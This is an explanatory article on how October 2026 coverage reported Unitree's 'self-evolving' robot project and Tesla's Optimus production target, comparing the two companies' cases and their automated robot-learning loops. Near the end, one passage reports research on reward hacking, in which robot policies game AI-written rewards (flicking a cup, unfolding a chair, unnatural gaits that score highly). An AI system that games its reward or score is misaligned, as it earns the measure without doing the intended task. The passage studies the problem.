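# Unitree and Tesla Optimus in October 2026: what the coverage claimed and what each company had shown

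## The October 2026 headlines and where their claims came from

In late October 2026, TechRadar ran the headline "Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids ...". Unitree, a Chinese company that started with robot dogs, and Tesla, the American electric-car maker behind Optimus, are two of the best-known makers of humanoids, robots with two arms, a torso and usually two legs. Engineers had built humanoids as research projects for decades. In the 2020s several companies began making them in series, hoping to sell them for work in factories, shops and eventually homes.

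Both halves of the headline had a factual basis. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had spoken two days earlier about a project in which AI models would write and test robot software with less help from engineers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted to build 20,000 robots a week. The headline left out that Wang's project was still in preliminary research and that Musk's number was a goal far above any output Tesla had reported.

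### The companies and their robots

Wang founded Unitree in 2016, when he was 26. *The Robots Cometh*, Campbell's (2026) profile for Time magazine, follows him from robot dogs to humanoids and then to a nine-foot machine that carries a pilot. *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (China Daily, 2026) summarises the company's prospectus, which lists 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025, with nearly all of the humanoids sold in 2025.

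The G1, which Unitree released in May 2024, is its flagship humanoid. The H2 is larger, about as tall as an adult. On 21 October 2026, Unitree presented the H2-X, a variant of the H2 that it bills as a personal security guard, in a one-minute video that shows the robot kneeing and punching cars in a scrapyard. The company gave no price or release date, and in TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot*, Mark Wilson thought it unlikely to go on general sale. Wilson also called Unitree the world's biggest robotics manufacturer, which is at least arguable by number of humanoids. However, its 2025 revenue of 1.70 billion yuan is small beside that of industrial robot arm makers such as Fanuc of Japan.

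Musk announced Optimus in 2021 and has since made very large claims for it. *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026), an article for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., reports that he called it "probably the biggest product ever" on Tesla's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026. Optimus V3, the third version, is the one Tesla intends to mass-produce.

### Terms

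A robot is autonomous when it does a task with no person steering it. Autonomy ranges from performing one rehearsed routine to tidying a kitchen the robot has never seen. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. Companies use teleoperation to get jobs done and to record movements for training data. Autonomy and teleoperation can look identical on film, so a clip of a robot at work is weak evidence of autonomy unless the maker states who or what was in control.

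Generalisation is success on tasks, objects or places that were not in the training data. In August, RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quoted Wang's example of a robot that arrives in an unfamiliar household and completes about 80 percent of tasks from spoken or written commands. He calls that point the robot industry's "ChatGPT moment", after the chatbot whose release in late 2022 set off the boom in language models. Unitree had not reached that point. In the same week, Fortune (2026) reported that Wang had admitted the company's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task.

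A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Under Unitree's plan, a foundation model would do much of the reading and programming instead of a Unitree engineer.

It is easy to confuse a factory's production rate (what it makes now), its capacity (what its installed equipment could make) and its target (what managers hope to make). In his summary, Tiarsmith puts Tesla's current output at "several hundred" robots and its target at 20,000 a week, or a little over a million a year. He also cites a planned line in Texas with capacity for 10 million a year, or about 192,000 a week, but that figure is a target too until Tesla installs the equipment.

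### The order of events

The October coverage drew on earlier news about both companies. The Unitree news began in August, when the company listed its shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology firms. The Tesla news began in September with reporting by The Information, a subscription technology news site. The South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, then reported Wang's October speech for readers outside mainland China.

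| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Unitree's shares begin trading. Wang raises robot "self-evolution" at a lunch afterwards |
| 20 August | Wang describes the project at the World Robot Conference in Beijing |
| 25 September | The Information publishes its report on Optimus |
| 21 October | Unitree releases the H2-X video. Tesla publishes its third-quarter update |
| 22 October | Wang speaks at Unitree's conference in Hangzhou. The South China Morning Post reports the speech |
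| 24 October | TechRadar publishes David Nield's article |

### One article, two titles

Nield's piece for TechRadar is a light-hearted round-up. The line under the title reads "The robots are (still) coming", and Nield says the good news is that they will start by tidying up after us. He opens by saying that robots are making "fewer and fewer glaring errors", and promises news from Unitree, Tesla and Figure, an American maker of humanoids. He credits the Unitree item to the South China Morning Post.

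The article circulated under two titles. One is the one about 20,000 robots a week. The other opens with the quotation "The beginning of The Matrix", refers to an AI system that will let humanoids "self-improve", and ends "and Tesla should be worried". The page's address contains the words of the first title, which suggests that the editors chose it first. But publishers often write separate titles for the page and for search engines, so both may have been in use at the same time.

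The two titles give nearly opposite accounts of the contest. In the first, Tesla is producing robots in large numbers while Unitree promises a leap. The second presents Unitree's software as a threat and leaves out Tesla's production. Neither mentions Figure. The news didn't change between the two titles. An editor can write either one from the same three updates by choosing which company to present as in danger.

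The body of the article also contradicts itself. Near the top, Nield writes that Unitree's system will let humanoids "effectively improve on their own, without any input from human engineers". Further down, he writes that people will still be involved in "providing feedback and assessing performance", and that full automation is the ultimate goal. *Unitree Says 'self-evolving Robots' Are Next for Humanoids* (LampLighter, 2026), a reader's post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, reproduces this later passage and also quotes Wang, whose own words are milder than either of Nield's statements. He expected better AI models to do a growing share of the planning and revising, "reducing the need for human intervention".

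The qualification came too late for at least one reader, LampLighter, who posted the passage about human feedback and then asked whether the robots would be able to "build new versions of themselves". Nobody at Unitree had proposed that. The system improves control software, and the robots' bodies are still made in a factory.

### From Wang's speech to "the next big leap"

At least three sources worded the claim that robots would improve without engineers: Wang, in Chinese, then the South China Morning Post, then Nield. On the day of the speech, the Russian government newspaper Российская газета also summarised the Hong Kong report, in *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (2026), or "Chinese engineers will instil self-development in robots". That summary has the same quotation from Wang, almost word for word, including the part about reducing human intervention. It has nothing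 that matches "without any input from human engineers", and its headline presents engineers as the ones who will give robots this ability. So Nield, or an editor at TechRadar, probably added that phrase.

At least one change made a claim weaker. According to the Russian summary, Wang's automated loop could speed up the development of robot algorithms exponentially, while according to the passage from Nield's article it would only "accelerate" it.

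Wang's own descriptions also varied, which makes the exaggeration easier to understand. In August he described a clear role for people. *宇树科技王兴兴：公司正在推进让物理AI机器人模型自进化* (钛媒体, 2026), a news flash from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes him as saying that leading AI models would drive the process while Unitree set rules, constraints and tools. China Daily's report of the same speech, *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (于, 2026), describes AI systems and human engineers judging the results together. His October summary did not mention the engineers. *宇树科技正预研物理AI自进化大模型* (徐 and 刘, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that the AI model would gather papers, write code, train in simulation, test in the real world and then score the results itself. A reader who saw only that sentence might well conclude that no engineer was needed. However,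 it describes the loop Unitree wants to build, and people remain in that loop for now, according to both the August accounts and Nield's later passage.

The phrase "self-evolving robots" involves a smaller change to the claim. In the Chinese quotations, an AI model reads and writes code. In the Russian summary, the humanoid robots will write code and run simulations, and in TechRadar's title the robots themselves are self-evolving. Unitree's own wording invited this reading. Its Chinese name for the project translates as "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution" ("physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that controls machines), and in August Wang talked of "enabling robots to evolve themselves". But Unitree was describing a development system that produces better code for the next test, not a robot that rewrites itself while it works.

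Nield described the project as "the news from Unitree this week", but *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (陈, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leifeng, traces the idea to the lunch after the August listing. 于 used "self-evolving" in a headline nine weeks before TechRadar did. Российская газета also reports that Wang presented the project to the public on 22 October, so coverage had probably stopped mentioning the August announcement before Nield wrote about the project. The October speech did add a version number, V1.0, and according to Российская газета, Wang called the project the company's most important initiative of the year.

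The phrase "the next big leap" in TechRadar's title is harder to trace to anything Wang said. He called the work "very worthwhile to pursue" in August and the year's top initiative in October, which are statements about priorities. He did forecast a breakthrough in the Hangzhou speech, but he tied it to the rapid improvement of general AI models, especially GPT-6, according to *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026), a long report of the speech in the Chinese business magazine 企业家杂志. TechRadar's title in effect applies that forecast to the project. The magazine was more cautious about the project, noting that Unitree had mainly disclosed a technical approach and that the system's training efficiency, skill transfer and success rate in real settings all remained to be verified.

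### Was "Unitree Rehearsal" a mistranslation?

In the passage on Drudge Retort, Nield calls the project "Unitree Rehearsal", an odd name for a research programme. The name may come from confusing two Chinese words. 徐 and 刘 describe Unitree's work with the verb 预研 (yùyán), "to do preliminary research", which in speech differs from 预演 (yùyǎn), "rehearsal", only in the tone of the second syllable.

*宇树科技王兴兴：真的非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 快科技 on the afternoon of the speech, gave the project's name in quotation marks as "宇树预演", literally "Unitree Rehearsal". The English name is a correct translation of that, so the simplest version of the explanation, that an English-speaking reporter mistranslated 预研, does not hold up.

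"Rehearsal" seems more likely than not to be a mistake. If so, someone probably made it in Chinese, by mishearing the speech or choosing the wrong characters while typing it up. Xinhua and 企业家杂志 both name the project "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution", with the version number, and neither includes "Rehearsal". The word also appears in 快科技's sentence roughly where Xinhua has its verb. But this is an inference from the sound of two words. Unitree has issued no correction, and "Rehearsal" would be a plausible name for a system that tries things out in simulation first.

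If the inference is right, the only word in the speech that indicated the project's early stage was mistaken for a brand name, so the English-language coverage omitted how early the work was. 快科技 and 企业家杂志 also left this out and wrote that Unitree was "developing" the system, the same verb Nield used. Of the Chinese accounts of the speech, only Xinhua's describes the work as preliminary research, and it does so in the headline.

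### How a target became a ramp

The Tesla claim in the headline has a shorter history than the Unitree claim and is more distorted. Tiarsmith, writing on 29 September, describes 20,000 robots a week as Musk's stated production goal and says, "The figure is an aspiration, and it should be read as one." He adds that Tesla had reported no production result anywhere near it. He also says that three days earlier the technology site Gizmodo had contrasted the weekly goal with a more basic problem, which was that Tesla had yet to work out the robot's hands.

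Those articles drew on The Information's report about Tesla's trouble with Optimus, especially its hands. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and most readers learned of it through the electric-vehicle site Electrek and the science site Futurism. Tiarsmith acknowledges that Tesla had not confirmed the details about hands, suppliers and software. The September story therefore had better sourcing for the goal, which came from Musk himself, than for the obstacles.

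By 24 October the headline no longer mentioned the obstacles, and "wants to build" had become "production ramps up to hit". The new phrase could mean that production is rising towards 20,000 or that it has reached 20,000, but either reading implies that production is under way and leads to that number. Tesla had published its third-quarter update three days earlier, and Nield counted Tesla among the companies with "big updates", which may explain why the headline presented production as under way. The number itself did not come from that update, because it was already circulating as a target a month earlier.

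The wording matters because a factory making 20,000 robots a week would match or exceed, every week, Unitree's total G1 output over nearly two and a half years. Wang told the Hangzhou audience that Unitree had produced between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s since May 2024, according to 快科技, which described the G1 as the world's best-selling humanoid. If Tesla had been anywhere near 20,000 a week, that would have been a major story in its own right rather than a subordinate clause in a headline about another company.

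### Other headlines from the same weeks

TechRadar could have framed the story differently. Tiarsmith's full headline includes the same figure of 20,000 a week but adds that there is "one problem", which is that Tesla "Still Can't Get The Hands To Work". It is no less eye-catching than TechRadar's, but readers would take from it that Tesla has a goal and an obstacle, rather than that production is surging. Tiarsmith's headline also presents claims from The Information's anonymous sources as settled fact, though the article's text corrects this.

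Chinese outlets chose very different headlines for Wang's speech. The financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) published *宇树科技王兴兴：AI模型的输入输出和真实机器人的对齐是具身智能迈过ChatGPT时刻最核心挑战* (2026) before noon that day. Its title describes matching the inputs and outputs of AI models to real robots as the core challenge on the way to a ChatGPT moment. 快科技 led with Wang's fear of wasting a single day. Xinhua led with the self-evolving project and made clear that it was at an early stage.

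The headlines reported Wang's forecast less accurately than his other claims. He estimated that a breakthrough would take one to two years if things went fast and two to three if they went slowly. The next morning, China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) gave only the faster estimate. Two days later, the title in 企业家杂志 gave only the slower one, placing the breakthrough in the next two or three years.

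## Three views of who was ahead

TechRadar's two titles suggested opposite leaders and gave no reason for either. Elsewhere, analysts, reporters and the two chief executives gave reasons for three positions: that Unitree was ahead, that Tesla was ahead, and that it didn't yet matter who was ahead because nobody had shown a humanoid doing varied work reliably. Few people held only one position, and Musk made remarks that supported all three.

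### The case for Unitree

Wang discussed Unitree's products only at the beginning and end of his 36-minute speech in Hangzhou, according to *宇树10周年，王兴兴：我劝你相信AI* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) that the financial site Wallstreetcn republished. In the long middle part, he urged the audience to believe in AI and added that he did not yet believe in it firmly enough himself. This was a strange focus for the head of a hardware company, and GeekPark offers a commercial explanation.

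Wang admitted that Unitree was still a new company and that it was "not very realistic" for it to build the same models as the world's leading AI firms. It would develop some models itself and work with outside companies on others. He thought the outside models were nearly ready, with planning and navigation more or less solved. The models' inputs and outputs still had to be matched to real robots, whose sensors and motors always have some error, but he expected that to be solved quickly too.

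极客公园 concluded from these remarks that if companies such as OpenAI and Google end up supplying the robot's "brain", and the brain keeps getting better and cheaper, the contest comes down to who can make reliable bodies at the lowest cost and the largest scale. Wang did not draw that conclusion in the remarks 极客公园 quotes, but it fits his priorities. He ranked mass manufacturing of hardware as what would matter most, ahead of models. He said real adoption would take at least ten million robots a year, the same number that Tesla gives as the long-term capacity of its Texas line.

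The argument depends on three predictions: general AI models will become good enough to run robots, any robot maker will be able to buy access to them, and robots will then differ mainly in the price and reliability of their bodies. It also depends on the claim that Unitree already makes robot bodies more cheaply than its competitors.

The fullest defence of the claim about the present was *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis and published in June. It compares Unitree with two older Chinese manufacturers, the drone maker DJI and the electric-car maker BYD. It argues that each company took control of one expensive and difficult component, sold an early product to a small group of willing buyers, and used the income and a growing network of suppliers to reach the next market. DJI's component was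 the flight controller. Its first Phantom drone, in 2013, had no built-in camera and could fly for ten minutes. By 2016–17 DJI had about 70% of the world's consumer drone market, and several competent rivals had given up or were about to.

Unitree's component is the actuator, the combined motor and gearbox that moves a joint. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that actuators make up 50% to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. The traditional design pairs a small motor with a gearbox that multiplies its force thirty times or more, and the gears need very fine machining. Unitree chose a bigger motor with a simple gearbox, usually with a ratio under 20 to 1. This design can cost up to 80% less. It is also faster to change. Unitree can turn a redesign into a sample within weeks, while a Western company may need more than three months.

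The drawback is heat, because the motor does work that the gears would otherwise do. It therefore draws more current, and heat rises roughly with the square of the current. Early G1s overheated after holding a small load for two or three minutes. By June 2026 the robot could carry 5 kilograms with its arms bent for 10 to 15 minutes, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They had no access to Unitree's durability tests, so the case for the hardware's reliability is weaker than the case for its price. Still, the longer carrying time is the sort of improvement between batches that one would expect from the comparison with DJI.

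The willing buyers were universities and AI laboratories, and their purchases made the G1 the leading platform for humanoid research. These buyers help Unitree even when they order few robots, because the methods they develop on a G1 work first on that robot. Campbell reports that Nvidia, the American chip company, announced in June that it would put its Jetson Thor chip into Unitree's H2 for sale to research institutions. That gives them another reason to build on Unitree's hardware. Campbell also quotes Musk: "We don't see any significant competitors outside of China."

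Knuhtsen and colleagues go further and argue that the G1 is already economical to use. They model a G1 that moves light bins between machines in a warehouse while a person steers it the whole time. In their model, the robot pauses for 5 to 10 minutes after every 10 to 15 minutes of work and lasts only two years. Even so, they find that it costs less than the $30 an hour they assume for a human worker. This part of their argument doesn't depend on progress in AI. If it is right, Unitree can sell to warehouses while it waits for better models.

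Relying on outside models is a problem because competitors can use them too. Knuhtsen and colleagues count about 200 humanoid companies in China, all of which benefit from the same network of suppliers. They argue that what sets Unitree apart is that it makes more of the robot itself, including motors, gearboxes and depth cameras, while its main Chinese rivals, UBTech and AgiBot, still rely on outside manufacturers. That seems fair for 2026, though both rivals are working to close the gap.

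Politics could also weaken the argument for the cheapest robot body, because a low price doesn't help in a country that bans the robot. Campbell reports that in June three American lawmakers introduced a bill to ban Chinese robots that the government considers a threat to national security.

### The case for Tesla

Musk, by contrast, said on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call in July 2026 that Optimus would be the hardest product the company had ever tried to scale up, because "everything on the robot is new". A car maker can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but for Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

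He was warning that production would start slowly, but his point also supports the case for Tesla. If nobody can buy the parts in quantity, a company that can design them and make them by the million has the advantage. Unlike any specialist robot maker, Tesla has done something like that with electric cars.

The second half of the case concerns AI. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said on the same call that Optimus uses the approach behind Full Self-Driving, the company's driving software, which turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. The Full Self-Driving team now works on the robot too. Musk had already claimed, on Tesla's third-quarter call in 2025, that the company was "the leader in real-world AI".

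Tesla also designs its own chips. It plans to put its AI5 chip, which has roughly ten times the computing power of the AI4, into Optimus around April 2027, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Tesla also chose the robot's shape partly to suit its AI. Elluswamy argued that a robot with human proportions and dexterity can learn by watching people, such as workers in Tesla's factories. A company that buys its robot's AI from a supplier has to fit it to a body that other engineers designed for other reasons.

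On the October call, Musk conceded that Tesla has millions of cars on the road collecting training data but no such fleet of robots. His remedy is the "Optimus Academy", where large numbers of robots would practise a wide range of tasks. He wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for it, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. The robots would start with what they had learned from human data, then improve by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in simulation and in the real world.

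Tesla argues that building more robots would produce more practice data, which would make the model more capable and further robots worth building. Musk did not expect to deliver any robots to outside companies until about the end of 2027. Until then, Tesla can use them in its own large factories, where it can tolerate failures that would lose another supplier a customer.

Tesla's written update for the third quarter supports the manufacturing side. According to 胡, the company said it had started making Optimus on its high-volume line in Fremont, California, and described these as its first production-quality robots. Tesla expected to keep changing the hardware and the process, but said it had proved the process suitable for a commercial product. The update gave no output figure.

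Tesla can clearly afford a longer and more expensive attempt than Unitree can. It spent $2.76 billion on research and development in that quarter, while Knuhtsen and colleagues put Unitree's planned spending on AI research at almost $300 million. The comparison is rough because Tesla's figure covers cars and everything else. Musk also has a motive to spend the money. He believes humanoids will become the world's largest industry and may one day outnumber people, according to *马斯克：人形机器人将成为全球最大产业 明年年末有望实现Optimus对外交付* (2026), from the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网).

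Some of the integration that is supposed to put Tesla ahead has yet to be built. Musk said in July that suppliers make the circuit boards for Optimus to Tesla's designs, and that the "much more vertically integrated" robot would be Optimus 4, a later model for the Texas factory. He also said that a shortage of AI chips would hold back production unless Tesla built Terafab, a chip plant for which it had not yet announced a location.

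It is also unclear how much Tesla's experience with cars will help, and 易 considers the benefit unproven. Electrek pointed out earlier in 2026 that even with a car, the Cybertruck, Tesla took more than a year to go from first production to meaningful volume.

### The case that neither lead mattered yet

In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, published by Electrek the day after Tesla's October call, Lambert (2026) reported that Tesla still had to solve problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI. He wrote that XPeng, a Chinese car maker developing a humanoid, and Boston Dynamics, the American company behind the Atlas robot, face the same problems. If every serious maker is stuck on them, a ranking by output or share price is weak evidence of who will solve them.

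Wang's August admission about retraining supports this view. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from …* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that Wang thought this inability to adapt was holding back the whole industry. He also said that robots' movements could go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters", which is where a hand meets an object. A humanoid that needs new training for every job is in practice a special-purpose machine, and a factory can usually buy a simpler one.

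Josef Chen reached a similar conclusion after visiting Unitree's factory in Hangzhou. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) argues that Western companies will make the machines that build robots. Chen has an interest in that thesis because he is an investor and founded a robotics company, KAIKAKU. He writes that humanoids are "mostly toys for researchers" until they reach the ChatGPT moment. Unitree's filings support this claim better than his own impressions do, because they show that research and education bring in most of the company's humanoid revenue and industrial work very little.

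Chen also thinks an early lead might not last, because "a product without a job changes every year." In the building where Unitree makes its motors, he saw one or two automated lines and, on the rest of the floor, people at old-fashioned winding machines. He thought this made sense because labour is a small share of Unitree's costs and the product is still changing. Design changes are a bigger risk for Tesla, which has installed most of a line for a million robots a year while, by Musk's account, parts of the design are still in flux. If the robot that finally proves useful differs much from today's, Tesla will have to refit a factory, whereas Unitree will only have to replace some cheap winding machines.

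易 states that the number of humanoids a company makes has so far shown no stable relation to how well they work. A company could make a million robots a year and still struggle to sell them if they cannot do tasks worth paying for.

DJI's early lead in drones mattered a great deal, even though its first Phantom was not much use. Sceptics therefore have to show not only that humanoids cannot yet do varied work, but also that what the companies are building up now, such as suppliers, low costs, factories and data, will be worth little once robots can. Of the three, only Chen really argues for that, and he gives just one reason. Lambert's and Wang's points show that the race is at an early stage, but somebody could still be ahead in it.

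### Where the premises conflict

Musk and Wang agreed with the sceptics on the main fact. On Tesla's July call, Musk said, "There is no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks," and that included Optimus. The two men disagreed about how anyone would get from there to a useful robot.

They disagreed most sharply about whether a robot maker can buy the AI that controls its robots. If Wang is right, much of Tesla's spending on its own AI will produce something that competitors can rent. If Musk is right, Unitree will have many cheap robots that need AI no outside company is designing for them. The answer may depend on how hard it is to match a general model to the errors of a particular robot's sensors and motors, a step Wang considered nearly finished. If it proves difficult, designing the robot, the chip and the model together should help. Unitree plans to do this work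 with a self-evolving system, without first building a leading AI model, but 极客公园 points out that the system depends on outside models getting better.

Musk's claim that there is no supply chain also conflicts with the account of Knuhtsen and colleagues, who write that Chinese suppliers to the drone and car industries already make many of the motors, encoders and batteries that robots need, and that Tesla buys from Chinese suppliers for Optimus. Both accounts could be partly true. Musk was talking about millions of robots a year with hands as dexterous as a human's, while Unitree makes tens of thousands of robots, many of them for buyers who do not need good hands. But the more parts a company can buy ready-made, the less Tesla gains from being able to make everything itself.

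The views also differ on what counts as "useful work". Knuhtsen and colleagues count any task that produces economic output for a business, even when a person steers the robot throughout. Musk dismissed other companies' impressive videos because the robots in them were "pre-programmed or remote controlled". Unitree has crossed an important threshold by the SemiAnalysis standard, but nobody has by Musk's, under which the sceptics are right for now.

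Most of these disputes are about four questions of fact. The first is whether the learning systems work, since Unitree's automated loop and Tesla's Academy are both supposed to turn an existing strength into skills the robots lack. The second is what the robots can do alone, which the sceptics treat as the test of everything else. The third is how many robots each company can build, which matters most to the case for Tesla because the Academy needs thousands of robots before it can teach them much. The fourth is how reliable the two companies' forecasts are. Wang's case depends on general models soon being good enough, and Musk's depends on Tesla fixing the hands, the durability and the AI by about the end of 2027. Without those two predictions, Unitree leads in cheap research robots, and Tesla has a new production line with no published output.

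## How each company says its robots learn

Wang and Musk both wanted robots that could do unfamiliar work. To get them, Wang planned to have AI models take over much of the engineering, while Musk planned to have thousands of robots practise.

Both plans are ways to improve a robot's policy, the program (usually a neural network) that turns camera images and sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded examples of a task. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, and a formula called the reward scores each attempt. The training runs on computers, but engineers do a lot of work around it. They build the simulated scene, write the reward, watch the robot fail and decide what to change.

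### What Unitree already used

Since 2025, according to 企业家杂志, Unitree has used a pretrained model for whole-body movement that it developed with reinforcement learning. The model lets engineers train different movements in batches, and Wang says it has greatly improved efficiency. Kicks and dances suit the method because a simulator can easily score whether the robot follows the intended motion and stays on its feet. Handling objects is harder to simulate and score because the result depends on how the fingers press, slip and grip.

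For that kind of work, Unitree relies more on recorded data. In his August speech, which Leifeng published as an edited transcript, Wang said that most of the pretraining data for robot models should come from recordings of people or from the internet. Data from real robots would then be used to adapt the model to the machine. He gave the example of a model for tidying a meeting room, which switches between seven or eight tasks. Unitree collected the data and trained the model mainly in one room. According to Wang, a model with enough data from a fixed setting can succeed almost every time, but its success rate drops sharply when the objects or the room change. Results from a single room are therefore a weak test of what the model has learned.

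Unitree also works on world models, which predict what will happen next, often as video, so that a robot can compare possible actions before it moves. Wang said the company began this work in early 2020, set it aside at the end of that year because the results were poor, and resumed it in 2025. Unitree now puts more money and staff into AI models than into anything else. It calls its family of robot models UnifoLM and has released some of them for other developers to download.

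### The self-evolving loop

In October, Xinhua called "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1.0" a large model, but Wang described something closer to a process. AI agents (models that can use software tools and carry out a long series of steps) would do the work that engineers do around the training.

| Step | The agents' part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Choose the skill and supply rules, experience, limits and tools |
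| Research | Find papers, results and open-source code | None in Wang's description |
| Programming | Write the control code | None in Wang's description |
| Simulation | Train and check the code | Provide a realistic simulator |
| Real test | Run the code on a robot | Keep the test safe and reset the scene, unless Unitree automates this |
| Scoring | Score some or all of the results | Score some of them, in the August version |
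| Feedback | Revise the code and start again | Decide when the skill is good enough to use |

Wang said the code would run in simulation before it ran on a real robot. He did not say who would provide the simulator, keep the real tests safe, reset the scene or make the final decision, though someone has to do each of these in any such test.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to pick up a cup by its handle (an illustration, not a Unitree test). The engineer gives the agents a description of the task, access to a simulator and a limit on how fast the arm may move. The agents look up research on grasping and find published code to adapt. They could then write a program that finds the handle in the camera image and moves the fingers to it, or write a reward and let a policy learn the movement. Wang's description covers both approaches, and he told the August audience that coding agents already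 did well at programming simple reinforcement learning.

A simple reward might give one point when the fingers touch the handle and five when the cup is ten centimetres above the table, and deduct points for tilting the cup. Thousands of simulated robots attempt the task at once. The agents compare several versions of the reward, drop the weak ones and send the best policy to a real robot. The real robot's fingers might close a centimetre short of the handle in seven of ten attempts. The agents receive that result and the video, and might correct the camera's position in the simulator or add some error to the simulated sensors before the cycle starts again.

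According to Leifeng's transcript, Wang said in August that the scoring included people because they can easily tell a good result from a bad one. He didn't mention them in October. He may have been shortening the same explanation, or the plan may have changed.

企业家杂志 called training efficiency, skill transfer and the success rate unproven, but all three can be measured. Training efficiency is how much engineers' time, computing and robot time each new skill requires. Skill transfer is how much work on one task helps with the next, and the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in a real room. Unitree had given no figure for any of them by late October.

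### Research groups had already built similar loops

The early examples come from Nvidia. In Eureka, a language model wrote rewards as code, a simulator trained a policy on each one, and the training statistics went back to the model for another round. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks in 29 simulated environments. Its successor, DrEureka, was tested on a real robot dog, Unitree's Go1. With a reward that Eureka had found in simulation alone, the real dog stood still. DrEureka's language model also chose how much to vary friction and other physical properties during training, and the dog walked at 1.83 metres per second with its best policy, compared with 1.32 with the human-designed one.

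Those systems automated one or two steps, but more recent ones automate most of the loop. *From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboCoach, a system that was given a written task and some starting code. It wrote training code, ran it, examined the error messages, training curves and videos of the attempts, and revised the code. In tests with seven language models on 32 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 73%, compared with 60% for the expert-written reference code that came with the simulators. Feedback accounts for much of the gain. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the success rate was 40% when the model wrote the code in one go and 80% when it used the full loop.

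Lei and colleagues also tried four tasks on real robots in two laboratories. After both sets of policies had further training on real data, RoboCoach's succeeded 68% of the time and the reference policies 51%. The reference code is a modest baseline, though, and an engineer who spent as long on one task as RoboCoach did might well improve on it too.

The closest published match to Unitree's plan is a system from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) described it in June, two months before Wang announced his project. Its coding agents read the literature, form hypotheses, rewrite the training code and test the result on real robots. The largest set-up had eight stations, each with two arms and its own agent. The agents copied useful changes from each other and dropped ideas that did not work.

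For each task, people first recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the automatic scoring had to be. Agents then wrote the scoring program and a routine for resetting the scene, and people assessed both before the researchers locked them. After that the agents worked without human help. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as cutting a zip tie and fitting pins into four-millimetre holes. One robot took more than an hour and a half to get close to the pin task's target of 50 successes in a row, and eight robots took about 40 minutes.

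This is strong evidence that agents can run the whole loop on hardware, but the 99% success rate allows for retries. Xiao and colleagues counted a task as a success if the robot managed it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time on each would reach 99%. They were not independent, since the robot could react to its last failure. The resets also placed the robot just before the hardest part of a task, such as pushing in a pin, to focus training time there. A cup-lifting robot with the same help would begin each attempt with its fingers near the handle.

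The agents in these tests also did not have to work with a walking humanoid. Unlike a two-armed station, which stays in place when an attempt fails, a humanoid can fall over, break something or need a person to stand it up again.

ENPIRE's code is public, so Unitree's rivals can also build on it. If the loop gives Unitree an advantage, it will more likely come from having plenty of cheap robots to test on than from the idea.

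### Where the loop can fail

A reward for the cup's height doesn't specify how the robot should lift it, so a policy could trap the cup against a wall and push it upwards, or flick it into the air, and still earn the five points. AI-written rewards have this problem in practice. Li, Luo and colleagues describe one that was meant to teach a robot to fold a chair but encouraged it to unfold the chair. They also cite a study of simulated humanoids in which 9 of 67 policies for walking and crawling scored above 75% of a reference reward. Two human raters judged all nine unnatural, but an agent choosing by score alone would have kept exactly those nine.

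**The simulator.** The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a skill moves from simulation to a physical robot. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HARBOR*, measured it for policies that agents had produced almost from start to finish, including the simulated task, the reward and the training code. They ran 4,096 simulated attempts for each of five training runs, then ten attempts on a real robot. These are the results for policies trained in IsaacLab, one of four simulators they used:

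| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 88.5% | 50% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 93.9% | 60% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp with a many-fingered hand | 96.7% | 90% |

The choice of simulator mattered too. The box-lifting policy from another simulator, MJLab, also had a perfect simulated score, so an agent that looked only at simulated results would have rated the two policies equal. But the MJLab policy lifted the real box in only two of ten attempts. People also helped with the transfer by supplying recordings from the real robot and commenting on how widely the simulator should vary an object's mass and position.

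For the cup, the gap might come from a handle more slippery than the simulated one, or from a finger motor that responds slightly late. These errors matter most at the very end of a movement, where Wang said robots tend to miss.

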